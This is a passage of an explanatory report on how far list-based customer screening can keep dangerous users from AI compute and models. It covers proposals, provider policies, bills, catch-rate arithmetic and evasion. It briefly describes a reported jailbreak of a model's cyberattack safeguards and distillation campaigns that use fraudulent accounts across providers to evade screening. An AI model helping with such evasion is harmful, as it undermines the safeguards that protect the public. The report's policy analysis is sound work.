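# How much list-based customer screening can catch when access to AI is dangerous

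## Customer screening and the plans to apply it to AI

"Know your customer" (KYC) is the banking term for the checks a business makes to establish who a customer is, who owns it and how risky it is. The law requires banks to make these checks because governments want to keep money launderers, terrorists and sanctioned states out of the financial system, and most of them eventually need an account. Part of KYC is list-based screening, in which the bank compares a customer's name and details with lists of restricted people, companies or places, and blocks or reviews the matches.

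Since about 2023, researchers, legislators and AI companies have proposed applying these checks to artificial intelligence. The checking would be done by compute providers and model providers. Compute providers, of which Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the best known, rent out the chips and data centres that train and run AI models. Model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to finished models through a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Most of their customers are harmless, but a few want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, work for a hostile army, or want to copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. The plans borrow different parts of the banks' procedure, so they differ a good deal in which of these people they could stop.

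### How a bank takes on a customer

American banks work under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which amended it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, set out the duties that follow from these laws and use them as a template for AI. A furniture importer that applies for a business account would go through roughly these steps:

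1. The bank collects details. From the company it wants a name, proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. From the people behind the company it wants full names with any aliases, dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and the numbers of their identity documents.
2. It verifies the details by inspecting documents and looking the company up in government registers.
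3. It finds the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, whatever name stands on its papers. One US Treasury definition covers anyone who exercises substantial control or owns at least 25 percent.
4. It screens all these names against lists. Software raises an alert when a name comes close enough to an entry, and an employee then compares birth dates, nationalities and addresses to decide whether the two are the same person.
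5. It rates the risk. A company with owners in several countries and an unclear source of money gets "enhanced due diligence", which means more questions and more documents.
6. It monitors the account for as long as the customer keeps it, looking for payments that do not fit the business the customer described, and it screens the names again when the lists change.
7. It reports suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the Treasury.

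The procedure covers three separate questions: who the customer is, whether a government or the bank itself has restricted that party, and whether the customer is doing harm. The bank answers the first by collecting and verifying identity details and searching for the owner, and the second by screening. For the third, it has to rely on its risk rating and monitoring. A money launderer with a genuine passport and no record ought to pass identity verification, since he is who he says he is, and he passes screening too. After both checks, the bank still knows almost nothing about what he will do with the account.

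Screening can produce false negatives, which are customers the business should have stopped but did not, and false positives, which are harmless customers it flags or blocks. Suppose a bank screens 1,000 applicants, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. The software raises 40 alerts, and eight of them are correct. Its recall, the share of true matches that it finds, is 8 out of 10, or 80 percent. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are true matches, is 8 out of 40, or 20 percent. The other 32 alerts are false positives, and each takes an employee's time and delays an applicant.

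Now suppose that 15 more of the applicants launder money but appear on no list. Recall is still 80 percent, because the software had no entries to match them with. But the bank has stopped only 8 of 25 dangerous customers and has 17 false negatives instead of two. List coverage, the share of dangerous customers who are on the list, must therefore be measured separately. Here it is 10 out of 25.

### What a listing does in law

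The consequences of a match depend on the law or the provider's policy, and the main American lists differ widely in force. Readers of news reports may miss this because reporters use "blacklisted" for all of them.

| List | Who keeps it | Effect on a private American seller |
|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals (sanctions) | Treasury Department | Must freeze the party's property and refuse all dealings unless the Treasury permits them |
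| Entity List (export control) | Commerce Department | Needs a licence to send the party goods, software or technology that the export rules cover; other business stays lawful |
| Chinese military companies, or "Section 1260H" list | Defense Department | No general ban on selling to the company; the listing restricts the Pentagon's own contracting |
| High-risk jurisdictions | Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body | Banks in member countries examine customers from these places more closely |

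A match on the Pentagon's list of military companies does not necessarily make a sale illegal. According to *OpenAI and Google Supply AI Models to Blacklisted Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, OpenAI and Google sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has listed all three parent companies for alleged military ties, but the sales were legal under US rules at the time. A perfect name-matching system that also linked each subsidiary to its parent would have raised an alert in all three cases, and the sellers could lawfully have dismissed the alerts.

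The Entity List has a similar gap for AI, because export controls developed around things that cross borders. When Egan and Heim wrote, a listed company that could not buy a controlled chip could still rent time on one.

### Checks on rented computing power

Egan and Heim's proposal started from a gap in US export controls. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but no rule required American cloud companies to verify who was renting the same chips over the internet. A July 2023 bill would have banned remote use from China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed the ban because they expected American companies to lose market share while China built up its own capacity or rented elsewhere. Renting also allows control that exporting does not, because a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut it off at any time, while a chip can't be recalled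 once it has shipped. They wanted the US government to make providers identify their largest customers, and to restrict those customers case by case.

The scheme starts from a threshold. Only customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, would face the full checks. The measure is the total number of arithmetic operations, which a provider can work out from its own bills:

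operations = chips × seconds of use × useful operations per chip per second

A customer with 20,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. This customer would trigger them on about day 72 and day 116, which leaves the provider time to finish its checks before the customer reaches the threshold. Egan and Heim also expect few borderline cases. Most customers use far less computing power than a frontier developer does, and an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually goes through a sales team that already wants to know who will pay.

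They suggested starting at the computing power behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, which had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models were at that level. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. If the computing power behind leading models doubles every six to twelve months, as their figures suggest, the largest training runs grow between 8-fold and 64-fold in three years, and a fixed threshold would soon cover many ordinary customers. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer reach the same ability with less computing.

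Customers above the threshold would give the provider the identity and ownership details that a bank collects, a general account of what they want the computing power for, and the names of anyone they sublet it to. The provider would check the details against registers in the United States and abroad, look for red flags, and report high-risk customers to the government. Some flags require only a list check, as when a customer is named on the sanctions list or the Entity List, or comes from a country that the Financial Action Task Force has marked as high-risk. Others require judgement, as when directors currently hold posts at research institutions in a country of concern, the source of the company's capital is unclear, or large amounts of data flow to and from such a country. The provider would also flag requests for far more computing power than leading models need, and use that looks like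 training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models.

The scheme is therefore much broader than list-based screening, and in most cases a red flag leads to a report rather than a refusal. For companies on the Entity List, however, Egan and Heim recommend that the Commerce Department forbid providers to supply above-threshold computing without a licence. Providers would also keep records of the customers they served and those they turned away, for investigators to consult.

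Much of Egan and Heim's paper is about evasion, and it takes its precedents from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to split their deposits to avoid being reported, a practice known as structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a large project among several accounts or several cloud companies. Egan and Heim rely on a provider's existing fraud controls to catch customers who use several accounts at one company. For projects split among companies, they propose that providers share information, though antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other. They point out that the US antitrust authorities have accepted the sharing of cyber-threat data, and they mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of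 their files.

The other obvious way to evade screening is to buy through a shell company. Egan and Heim put some hope in a federal register of beneficial owners that was due to open in January 2024. The register now offers less help than they hoped, because the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025. But they expected determined buyers to keep hiding even with the register, and also suggested that a government team directly investigate some of the few very large customers.

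They expect the burden to be light because the threshold would leave so few customers to check. They acknowledge that KYC is usually more burdensome, citing an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Identity details should be easy to get, they argue, since any company of this size has already given them to its bank. The customer's purpose is harder to verify. Cloud companies promise privacy, and some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for the provider to look at a customer's data. A provider can therefore record what a customer says it is doing but has limited means of testing it. The proposal also includes no measurement of how many evaders it would catch. It relies on the comparison with banking, so its evidence can be no stronger than the banks' own record.

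*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how much cloud providers can see without opening a customer's files. Providers already hold billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. They often collect much more for marketing, to tune their services and to meet legal duties. The paper argues that a provider could probably use such data to tell a large training run from the everyday running of a finished model, and could estimate how much computing power the job has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to tell what data the customer is training on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test.

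Heim and colleagues would have compute providers secure the models in their data centres against theft, keep records, verify what customers claim, and cut off customers who break the rules. Providers would verify the type and size of the work as well as the customer's identity. The paper lists among the unsolved technical problems how reliably providers could classify the work of a customer who disguises a training run. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with laxer oversight unless other governments join in. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that sell access to ready-made models, so even a complete version of the scheme would not check a chatbot company's customers.

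In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify and record the identity of foreign account holders, to counter hackers who rent American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a duty to report foreign customers who train highly capable models. Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders in January 2024, but it did not get past the draft stage. American providers would have had to run a written customer identification programme and extend it to foreign resellers of their services. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and established who the beneficial owners were. Commerce could have restricted accounts for particular foreign persons or whole countries. A provider could have sought an exemption from the identification duties by running a programme to detect and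 deter abuse of its services, so the department was willing to accept monitoring of customers' behaviour in exchange for less identity checking.

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation ended the mandate for the training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place. The rule does not appear to have been finalised. Commerce has since focused on chip licences, including the 2026 rules on remote access.

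### The model providers' own rules

The companies' own rules matter most for day-to-day access to models, and they are based on a customer's location, legal status or ownership.

Location is the simplest criterion to screen on. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it supports its API, and treats all others as unsupported. This is the reverse of a sanctions list, because it names the places that are allowed. Anyone who uses or offers the service elsewhere risks losing their account. The check seems to depend partly on where a device has connected to the internet, and it produces some mild false positives. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns customers that they may still get an error message after returning home from an unsupported country.

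OpenAI's contract restricts access by legal status. An undated version of its *Business Terms* forbids use of its services in or for the benefit of embargoed countries, or for the benefit of anyone with whom trade law prohibits or restricts dealings. This covers the Treasury's sanctions list but does not obviously cover the Pentagon's list of military companies, which does not itself prohibit private dealings. The same terms require accurate account information and ban reselling access or using the model's output to develop competing models. These promises by the customer give OpenAI grounds to close an account once it has discovered a breach, but do not help it discover one.

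The companies have different rules about who may own their customers. Anthropic had long barred customers in China and some other regions, but companies from those regions kept buying access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Since September 2025, Anthropic has formally excluded any organisation more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the organisation itself operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). OpenAI is more permissive. It blocks direct access from China, but according to the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, it allows certain Chinese-owned companies to use its tools in countries where it can apply safeguards and watch for misuse. Google told the newspaper that its services are available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that forbid distillation.

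Anthropic therefore prohibits the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group from being a customer, while OpenAI and Google could accept it. Anthropic's rule is the strictest of the three and requires the most information, because applying it means tracing a customer's ownership through every layer of holding companies. The announcement does not give a procedure for this. A later section covers such ownership thresholds and how companies stay below them.

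On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed a stricter category than any provider had chosen. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both models for all customers. The order took effect at once, and The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check its users. The shutdown kept out every foreign national, but it also made every harmless customer a false positive. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and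 their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

As Anthropic understood it, the government was worried mainly because officials believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The order used nationality as a proxy for dangerousness, which is a poor proxy because an American can use a jailbreak as well as anyone. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June.

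Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that during the same weeks Washington asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Unlike a blacklist, which blocks named customers, vetted access gives the capability only to customers the provider has approved in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic already ran such arrangements for cybersecurity specialists. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access but objects to the way companies and governments have set them up. Nobody has published common criteria, and a customer who is refused has no clear means of appeal. The order to Anthropic also showed allied countries that they can lose a model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or to turn to models whose weights anyone can download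 and whose users no provider screens.

### Bills before Congress

No bill now before Congress seems to require KYC for access to AI models in general. The most developed bill on copying models is the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, introduced it on 5 August 2026 with one Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, and the Senate referred it to its Banking Committee. Within 180 days of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to determine which foreign persons of concern have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and which of them run networks of fraudulent accounts for such attackers. Commerce would publish a list of those who had attacked in the past year. It would add the companies to the Entity List, along with any subsidiaries they own at least half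 of, and the President would have to freeze their American property unless he granted a waiver.

The duty falls on the government. Model owners could choose to share information and would receive a guide to good practice, but the bill does not require them to check customers. It does give legal weight to checks they choose to make. Its definition of an attack covers extracting a model's capabilities without authorisation, to build or improve another model, by getting round the owner's identity verification, using false credentials or breaking terms that forbid such training.

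To identify attackers, the bill lets officials infer the purpose of requests from their volume, pattern and timing, their concentration on particular abilities of the model, the coordinated use of many accounts, and a match with the development schedule of a rival model. All of this is evidence of behaviour, and most of it is in the providers' logs. The names on the new list would therefore come largely from monitoring that somebody had already done, and a laboratory would be listed only after at least one attack that the government could trace to it.

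The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in April, uses nearly the same definitions but puts the Secretary of State in charge of the assessment. A milder House bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed in October. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that the bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards against distillation by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary exchange among developers of open models.

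One proposal does include compulsory checks on individual users, but their purpose is to verify age. The GUARD Act would require these checks for anyone who wants to use an AI chatbot, and IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* notes that ticking a box or typing a date of birth would not be enough. The checks would not identify dangerous users, and the bill does not require providers to look for them.

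### The harms that supporters have in view

The compute schemes target large training runs, above all those by companies that work for the Chinese military. Egan and Heim emphasise monitoring customers more than excluding them. They argue that governments cannot restrict activity they do not know about, and that a register of the biggest customers would give early warning of sudden advances at home and abroad and show officials which companies to approach about safety. They concede that the threshold misses smaller specialised models, some of which already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons or targeted cyberattacks, and they leave those dangers to other safeguards.

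The BLADE Act and related bills target copying, which is also one of the reasons for Anthropic's ownership rule. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican sponsor of the October bill, told Johnson that China can stay six to twelve months behind while American companies bear the expense, distil their models for "5 to 10% of the spend", and then overtake them when the American market falters. The BLADE Act's sponsors present it as a deterrent. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), a press release from the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, quotes Hagerty promising that the law will "expose and punish" the foreign entities responsible. The threat can deter only companies that could lose something through an American listing, such as export licences or bank accounts. According to Johnson, copying campaigns use hundreds of throwaway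 and resold accounts under false identities, so the accounts are usually not in the name of the company that a listing would hurt.

Anthropic adds military and intelligence use to the list of harms. It argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever its managers prefer and wherever its offices are. On that view, a subsidiary with a clean record is no safer than its parent, because the risk comes from the owner's home country. This argument supports a rule about ownership far better than it supports a list of known offenders. Such a rule would also produce many false positives, since most Chinese-owned businesses abroad presumably want the models for ordinary purposes.

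For cyberattacks and biological weapons, supporters of screening argue that access to AI should depend on how far a customer can be trusted. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a legitimate security firm that uses AI to find weaknesses in a bank's systems so that it can repair them. It argues that an AI company should be able to serve that firm without giving the same help to an unknown entity in North Korea. It presents customer checks partly as a way to restrict a dangerous capability until society has adapted and the provider can release it more widely. It acknowledges that checks add costs for companies, create barriers for some users, and put privacy at risk by tying a person's verified name to conversations that may be as intimate as therapy.

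Any country check would catch a North Korean buyer who gave a true address, but not a lone customer with a valid passport and an interest in pathogens. BlueDot Impact's suggestions for model companies, none of which involves looking a name up on a list, are better suited to the second customer. It suggests that companies verify identity with a document or a photograph, ask what the customer wants the capability for, request evidence of responsible use, draw up a profile of what would count as suspicious, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, and report suspicious activity to the police.

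## What a list can catch, in theory

List-based screening stops a dangerous customer only if four things go right. The customer has to be on the list, and has to apply under an identity that leads back to the entry. The provider's software then has to raise an alert, and the provider has to act on it. The share of dangerous customers it catches is therefore a product:

share caught = list coverage × traceable identity × matching × action

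Each factor is a share of the customers who remain after the factors before it:

- List coverage, as defined earlier, is a share of all dangerous customers.
- Traceable identity is the share of those listed customers who apply under their own name, or under another that the provider could connect to the entry. A subsidiary counts if the provider has, or can look up, a record of its listed parent.
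- Matching is the share of those traceable customers for whom the software raises an alert.
- Action is the share of those alerts after which the provider refuses the customer or closes the account.

The conditions matter because people on a list have more reason to hide than people who are not. Suppose that 30 of 100 dangerous customers are on the list and 15 of them apply under a traceable identity, as do 63 of the 70 unlisted customers. Then 78 percent of all the customers are traceable, but only half of the listed ones are. A provider that put 78 percent into the formula would overestimate its catch by more than half.

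Some invented figures show how the product behaves. Let list coverage be 30 percent, traceable identity 50 percent, and matching and action 90 percent each:

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.12

The provider stops 12 of 100 dangerous customers. Perfect matching software alone would raise that to 13.5 percent, perfect traceability alone to 24 percent, and a list with every dangerous customer on it to 40 percent. The share stopped is the product of the factors, and no factor can be larger than 1, so the share can't exceed the smallest factor. With coverage at 30 percent, 70 of the 100 customers are not on the list, and they get in however well the provider does everything else.

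Matching is also the easiest factor to measure. A provider can feed its software misspelled versions of listed names and count the alerts, then check its own files to see how staff handled them. It can't measure coverage or traceability without knowing about the dangerous customers it missed. The rates in the next section cover only matching, one of the four factors.

A rule against a whole category of customers can cover more of them than a list can. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority owners in China applies whether or not anyone has listed them, so it covers nearly all Chinese-owned companies. With the other figures unchanged, the provider would stop about 40 percent of the dangerous companies in that category, but it would also refuse the harmless ones. The companies that still got in would mostly be those whose owners it could not trace.

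### Rare customers and false alerts

Dangerous customers are rare, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones. A provider with 10 million customers, 100 of them dangerous, would raise about 10,000 false alerts if its software wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. With the shares above, it would also raise 13 or 14 true alerts and staff would act on 12, which works out to more than 800 false alerts for each dangerous customer stopped.

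The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) works through the same problem for lie-detector tests of staff at American security agencies. In one example, 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators, and the test is set to catch 16 of them. It would also mark about 1,600 loyal employees as deceptive, or 100 for each violator caught, even though the example assumes a more accurate test than the Council thought the polygraph could be. The Council found that the base rate, meaning the share of guilty people in the group, mattered far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing someone. The false-positive rate in the AI example is 160 times lower than in the polygraph example, but there are still about seven times as many false alerts for each true one, because dangerous customers are 200 times rarer and the screen finds a smaller share of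 them.

The polygraph comparison slightly overstates the burden of false alerts in list-based screening. A failed polygraph doesn't distinguish a spy from a loyal employee, so somebody has to investigate everyone who fails. When a customer shares a name with a sanctioned person, an employee can often resolve the alert by comparing birth dates. At ten minutes an alert, 10,000 alerts would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly one employee's working year, which a large AI company can easily afford. The burden is much greater if the company blocks accounts automatically and waits for complaints. It is also greater when the alert rests on something harder to check, such as a director's ties to a foreign university. A reviewer who sees more than 700 false alerts for every true one may also start dismissing alerts out of habit, which would lower the action factor.

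Rarity also limits what a provider can gain by matching names more loosely. Going from 90 percent to perfect matching stops one more dangerous customer in this example. If the looser setting doubled the false-positive rate, it would also produce another 10,000 false alerts.

A better remedy is to screen a group in which dangerous customers are more common. The Council describes a polygraph that detects half of all liars. When half of the criminal suspects tested are guilty, about 81 percent of those it marks as deceptive are guilty, but when one in 1,000 staff tested is a threat, only about 0.4 percent of those it marks are threats. This supports checking only the largest computing customers, as Egan and Heim propose, or only the applicants for a particularly dangerous capability. If ten of 10,000 such applicants were dangerous, a 0.1 percent false-positive rate would produce about ten false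 alerts, which a provider could investigate properly.

### Repeated tries

A customer refused by one provider can try another. Banks face the same problem, since a rejected borrower can keep applying elsewhere until one approves the loan by mistake. Broecker (1990), in *Credit-Worthiness Tests and Interbank Competition*, showed that when banks use imperfect and independent tests, the share of applicants who pass at least one rises with the number of banks.

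With the illustrative figures, a provider stops a traceable listed customer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. If five providers err independently, the chance that all of them stop the customer is 0.81⁵, or 35 percent, so at least one gives the customer access 65 percent of the time. The share of all dangerous customers that screening keeps out therefore falls from 12 percent with one provider to about 5 percent with five.

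Assuming that providers' errors are independent is probably too pessimistic for lists. Providers that screen against the same sanctions list with similar software will tend to miss the same spellings, so a customer rejected by one is likely to be rejected by the others. If their errors were identical, five tries would be no better than one, and the customer would get in 19 percent of the time. The true figure presumably lies between 19 and 65 percent, and closer to 65 if the decisions depend on the judgement of each company's reviewers. A customer who changes names between tries no longer counts as traceable.

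Shaffer (1997), in *The Winner's Curse in Banking*, calculated how much lenders gain from using a common test. Suppose that each of 20 banks has its own test, which classifies both good and bad borrowers correctly 90 percent of the time. Almost every good borrower gets a loan from one of the banks, but so do 88 percent of the bad ones, since the chance of failing all 20 tests is only 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. A single test shared by all the banks that was right only 53 percent of the time, slightly better than chance, would produce the same rate of loan losses.

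The result supports crude shared screening less than it appears to. A shared test that is right 53 percent of the time turns away 47 percent of good borrowers, who then have nowhere else to go. In one of Shaffer's examples, with more good borrowers and fewer defaults among the bad ones, a shared test had to be about 90 percent accurate to be as profitable for the banks as their own tests. AI providers are closer to that example because nearly all their customers are harmless, although a bad customer may do them or the public much more damage than a bad debt does.

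Providers could keep their own tests and share their refusals. If every provider honoured the first refusal, only the first try would count, and the listed customer's chance of getting through would drop from 65 percent back to 19 percent. Italy shares credit refusals in a similar way. According to Albertazzi, Bottero and Sene, lenders there can check the central bank's credit register to see whether other banks rejected an applicant in the previous six months, which lenders in most countries cannot do. Eccles and Siciliani (2022), in *Should lenders be able to observe who recently accessed a credit report?*, argue that a failed application to another lender is most informative when that lender is better at screening. Likewise, a small AI company would learn most from the refusals of a company with a large investigations team.

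The largest AI companies have begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models through distillation, though not about refused applicants in general. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies exchange this information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, called for wider exchange among model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes copiers who deliberately spread their requests over several providers so that no single one sees the whole campaign, and whose software switches to another route when a provider blocks them.

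New providers gain most from joining an exchange of refusals. Shaffer points out that a new bank attracts the borrowers whom older banks have already turned down, and the same should hold for a new seller of AI or computing power. Harmless customers have the most to lose, because someone whom one company refuses by mistake could otherwise try a competitor, but sharing passes the mistake on to every provider. Sharing refusals also doesn't catch a customer who returns under a different identity.

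### What people do when they expect a check

American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators did not enforce the duty until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. As Egan and Heim recount, banks then reported far more transactions, and their customers became more evasive at the same time.

Past catch rates are therefore a poor guide to future ones. Suppose a provider begins screening without announcing it and stops 12 of 100 dangerous customers. Once people learn of the screening, the share of listed customers who apply under a traceable identity drops from 50 to 20 percent. The provider now stops fewer than 5 in 100, even though its list is as good as before and its software would perform just as well in a laboratory test of matching.

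Deterrence, unlike hiding, increases the number of people a list keeps out. Suppose that customers do not hide any better, but 40 of the 100 decide applying is not worth the trouble. The provider then refuses about 7 of the remaining 60, down from 12, but it has kept out about 47 people in total. Refusals drop whether customers hide better or stay away, so a provider that counts only refusals cannot tell which has happened.

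Who would stay away? Shaffer's explanation of why rejected borrowers eventually stop applying is a useful start. They apply for as long as the chance of success, multiplied by the value of the loan, exceeds the cost of another application. If a provider or a government also punishes those it catches, a customer should apply when

chance of passing × value of access > cost of applying + chance of being caught × penalty

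A traceable listed customer passes 19 percent of the time. If access is worth $1,000 to this customer and an application costs $10, applying is worth $190 on average, so refusal alone will not deter the customer, but a penalty of about $220 or more would. The customer could instead buy a false identity, and will do so if it costs less than the expected penalty. An unlisted customer is nearly certain to pass, so the check should deter only those who overestimate it.

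Such overestimates may be common. The National Research Council thought that lenient polygraph programmes, which would identify few spies, could still deter some, especially if people were unsure how strict the test was. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) says the test's "mystique" may account for much of its usefulness, and cites field reports and indirect evidence that testing discourages violators or leads them to confess. List-based screening has less mystique. Governments publish most of their sanctions and export lists, so a person can look up whether he is on one. He can also learn how a provider screens by opening a few accounts and seeing which stay open, an easy experiment that isn't available to an employee facing a polygraph.

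The Council also worried that agencies trusting an imperfect test may relax their other precautions, and this worry applies to AI providers with little adjustment. If a provider watched customers less closely because they had passed a list check, dangerous customers who weren't on the list could do more harm than if the provider had never screened anybody.

### A company, a gang and a lone offender

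The four factors differ so much between kinds of customer that an average over all of them means little. Some direct evidence on list coverage exists for companies that work for the Chinese military. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies had published in 2020, and identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment. Only 8 percent were on US export-control or sanctions lists. If half of the listed suppliers applied under traceable identities, and matching and action were again 90 percent each, a provider would stop about 3 percent of such companies.

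Newer contracts suggest that coverage remains low. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts from the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024, and found that most faced no US sanctions or trade restrictions. Almost three-quarters were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those were founded after 2010. Officials who add names one at a time will always be behind in such a market. CSET's *Silicon Twist* found that none of seven vendors of AI chips to the Chinese military were on the US end-user lists, and it compares pursuing such vendors to "whack-a-mole".

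Counting companies may understate the lists' coverage, because the lists probably cover a larger share of the military's AI work than of its suppliers. Among contracts with a published value, state-owned groups won $243 million and companies without declared state ownership won $101 million, and some of the state-owned groups' research institutes are on the Entity List. The 8 percent figure is also only a rough proxy for coverage at an American AI company, because it describes suppliers to an army rather than a sample of the customers who apply to such companies.

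No comparable count seems to exist for criminals or lone offenders, and the entries for them in the table are judgements.

| Factor | State-linked company | Criminal group | First-time lone offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| List coverage | Low by number of companies (8 percent in the CSET sample), higher for the big state groups | Low: some leaders and front companies, few ordinary members | Practically zero |
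| Traceable identity | Mixed: own name, subsidiary or reseller | Low: stolen, rented or invented identities | High: usually his own name and card |
| Matching | Good if the provider knows the parent company | Weaker, because of aliases and common names | No entry to match |
| Action | Depends on the list, since some listings leave the sale lawful | High for sanctions matches | No alert to act on |

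State-linked companies are the hardest to deter because they have the most to gain from access and the most money to spend on evasion. When they use their own names, it may be because nothing forbids the sale. They can evade a ban on a scale that no individual could. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI laboratories. List coverage hardly matters in such a case, because a provider could list all three laboratories and still find none of their names on the applications.

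For a criminal group, traceability is likely to be the smallest factor even where coverage is good. A gang that makes its money from fraud already has other people's identity documents and payment cards, and it loses little when a provider closes an account. It has some reason to fear being identified, since the police may be looking for it, so a report to the authorities could deter it more than a refusal would.

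The lone offender shows the limit of lists most plainly. Like the money launderer with a genuine passport and no record, he passes both identity verification and screening. His list coverage is zero, so the whole product is zero, however good the software is. If anything discourages him when he applies for access, it is having to attach his name to his requests, and the provider could require that without a list.

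### Models that anyone can download

The arithmetic so far assumes that a customer rejected by every provider has no access to AI. For many purposes this is no longer true, because developers, many of them Chinese, publish capable models that anyone can download and run. Once a copy is on a private machine, nobody screens its users or can withdraw it.

The benefit of stopping a customer is then only the difference between what he could do with the restricted model and what he can do with the best downloadable one. If a downloadable model would let him do three-quarters of the harm, a provider that stops 12 percent of dangerous customers prevents about 3 percent of the harm those customers would have done. The benefit is largest for capabilities that only the newest restricted models have, and it falls close to zero once a downloadable model has them too. If Representative Harrigan is right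 that China can stay six to twelve months behind, a restriction would be useful for about a year or less.

Military users can already do some tasks without American providers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request from a Chinese military unit for a system built on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models for download. The unit wanted the system to translate, extract information from documents, and analyse flight paths and images. Customer screening by OpenAI or Anthropic could not have affected that purchase.

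A refused customer still needs chips to run a large model, so compute providers might stop some people whom model providers can't. But Egan and Heim left for later work the question of computing power used to run finished models, and a lone offender who rented a few chips to run a downloaded model would fall far below their threshold.

Downloadable models also make some false negatives much more harmful than others. If a fraudster gets past a provider's checks, the harm is roughly limited to what that fraudster does, but a laboratory that gets past them can distil the restricted model and publish the copy. Anthropic warns that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so people the provider had refused could get much of the same ability elsewhere. Stopping most capable laboratories is therefore not enough to prevent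 copying, because the provider has to stop all of them. If six laboratories tried, and the provider had a 90 percent chance of stopping each of them independently, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

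## Tests of name-matching software

Screening software that matched only identical names would miss a listed company that left a full stop out of its name. Banks therefore use "fuzzy" matching, which gives each pair of names a score, usually from 0 to 100, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold the bank has set.

### How software scores two names

The most common score starts from the edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one name into the other. A simple formula converts it into a similarity:

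similarity = 100 × (1 − edit distance ÷ length of the longer name)

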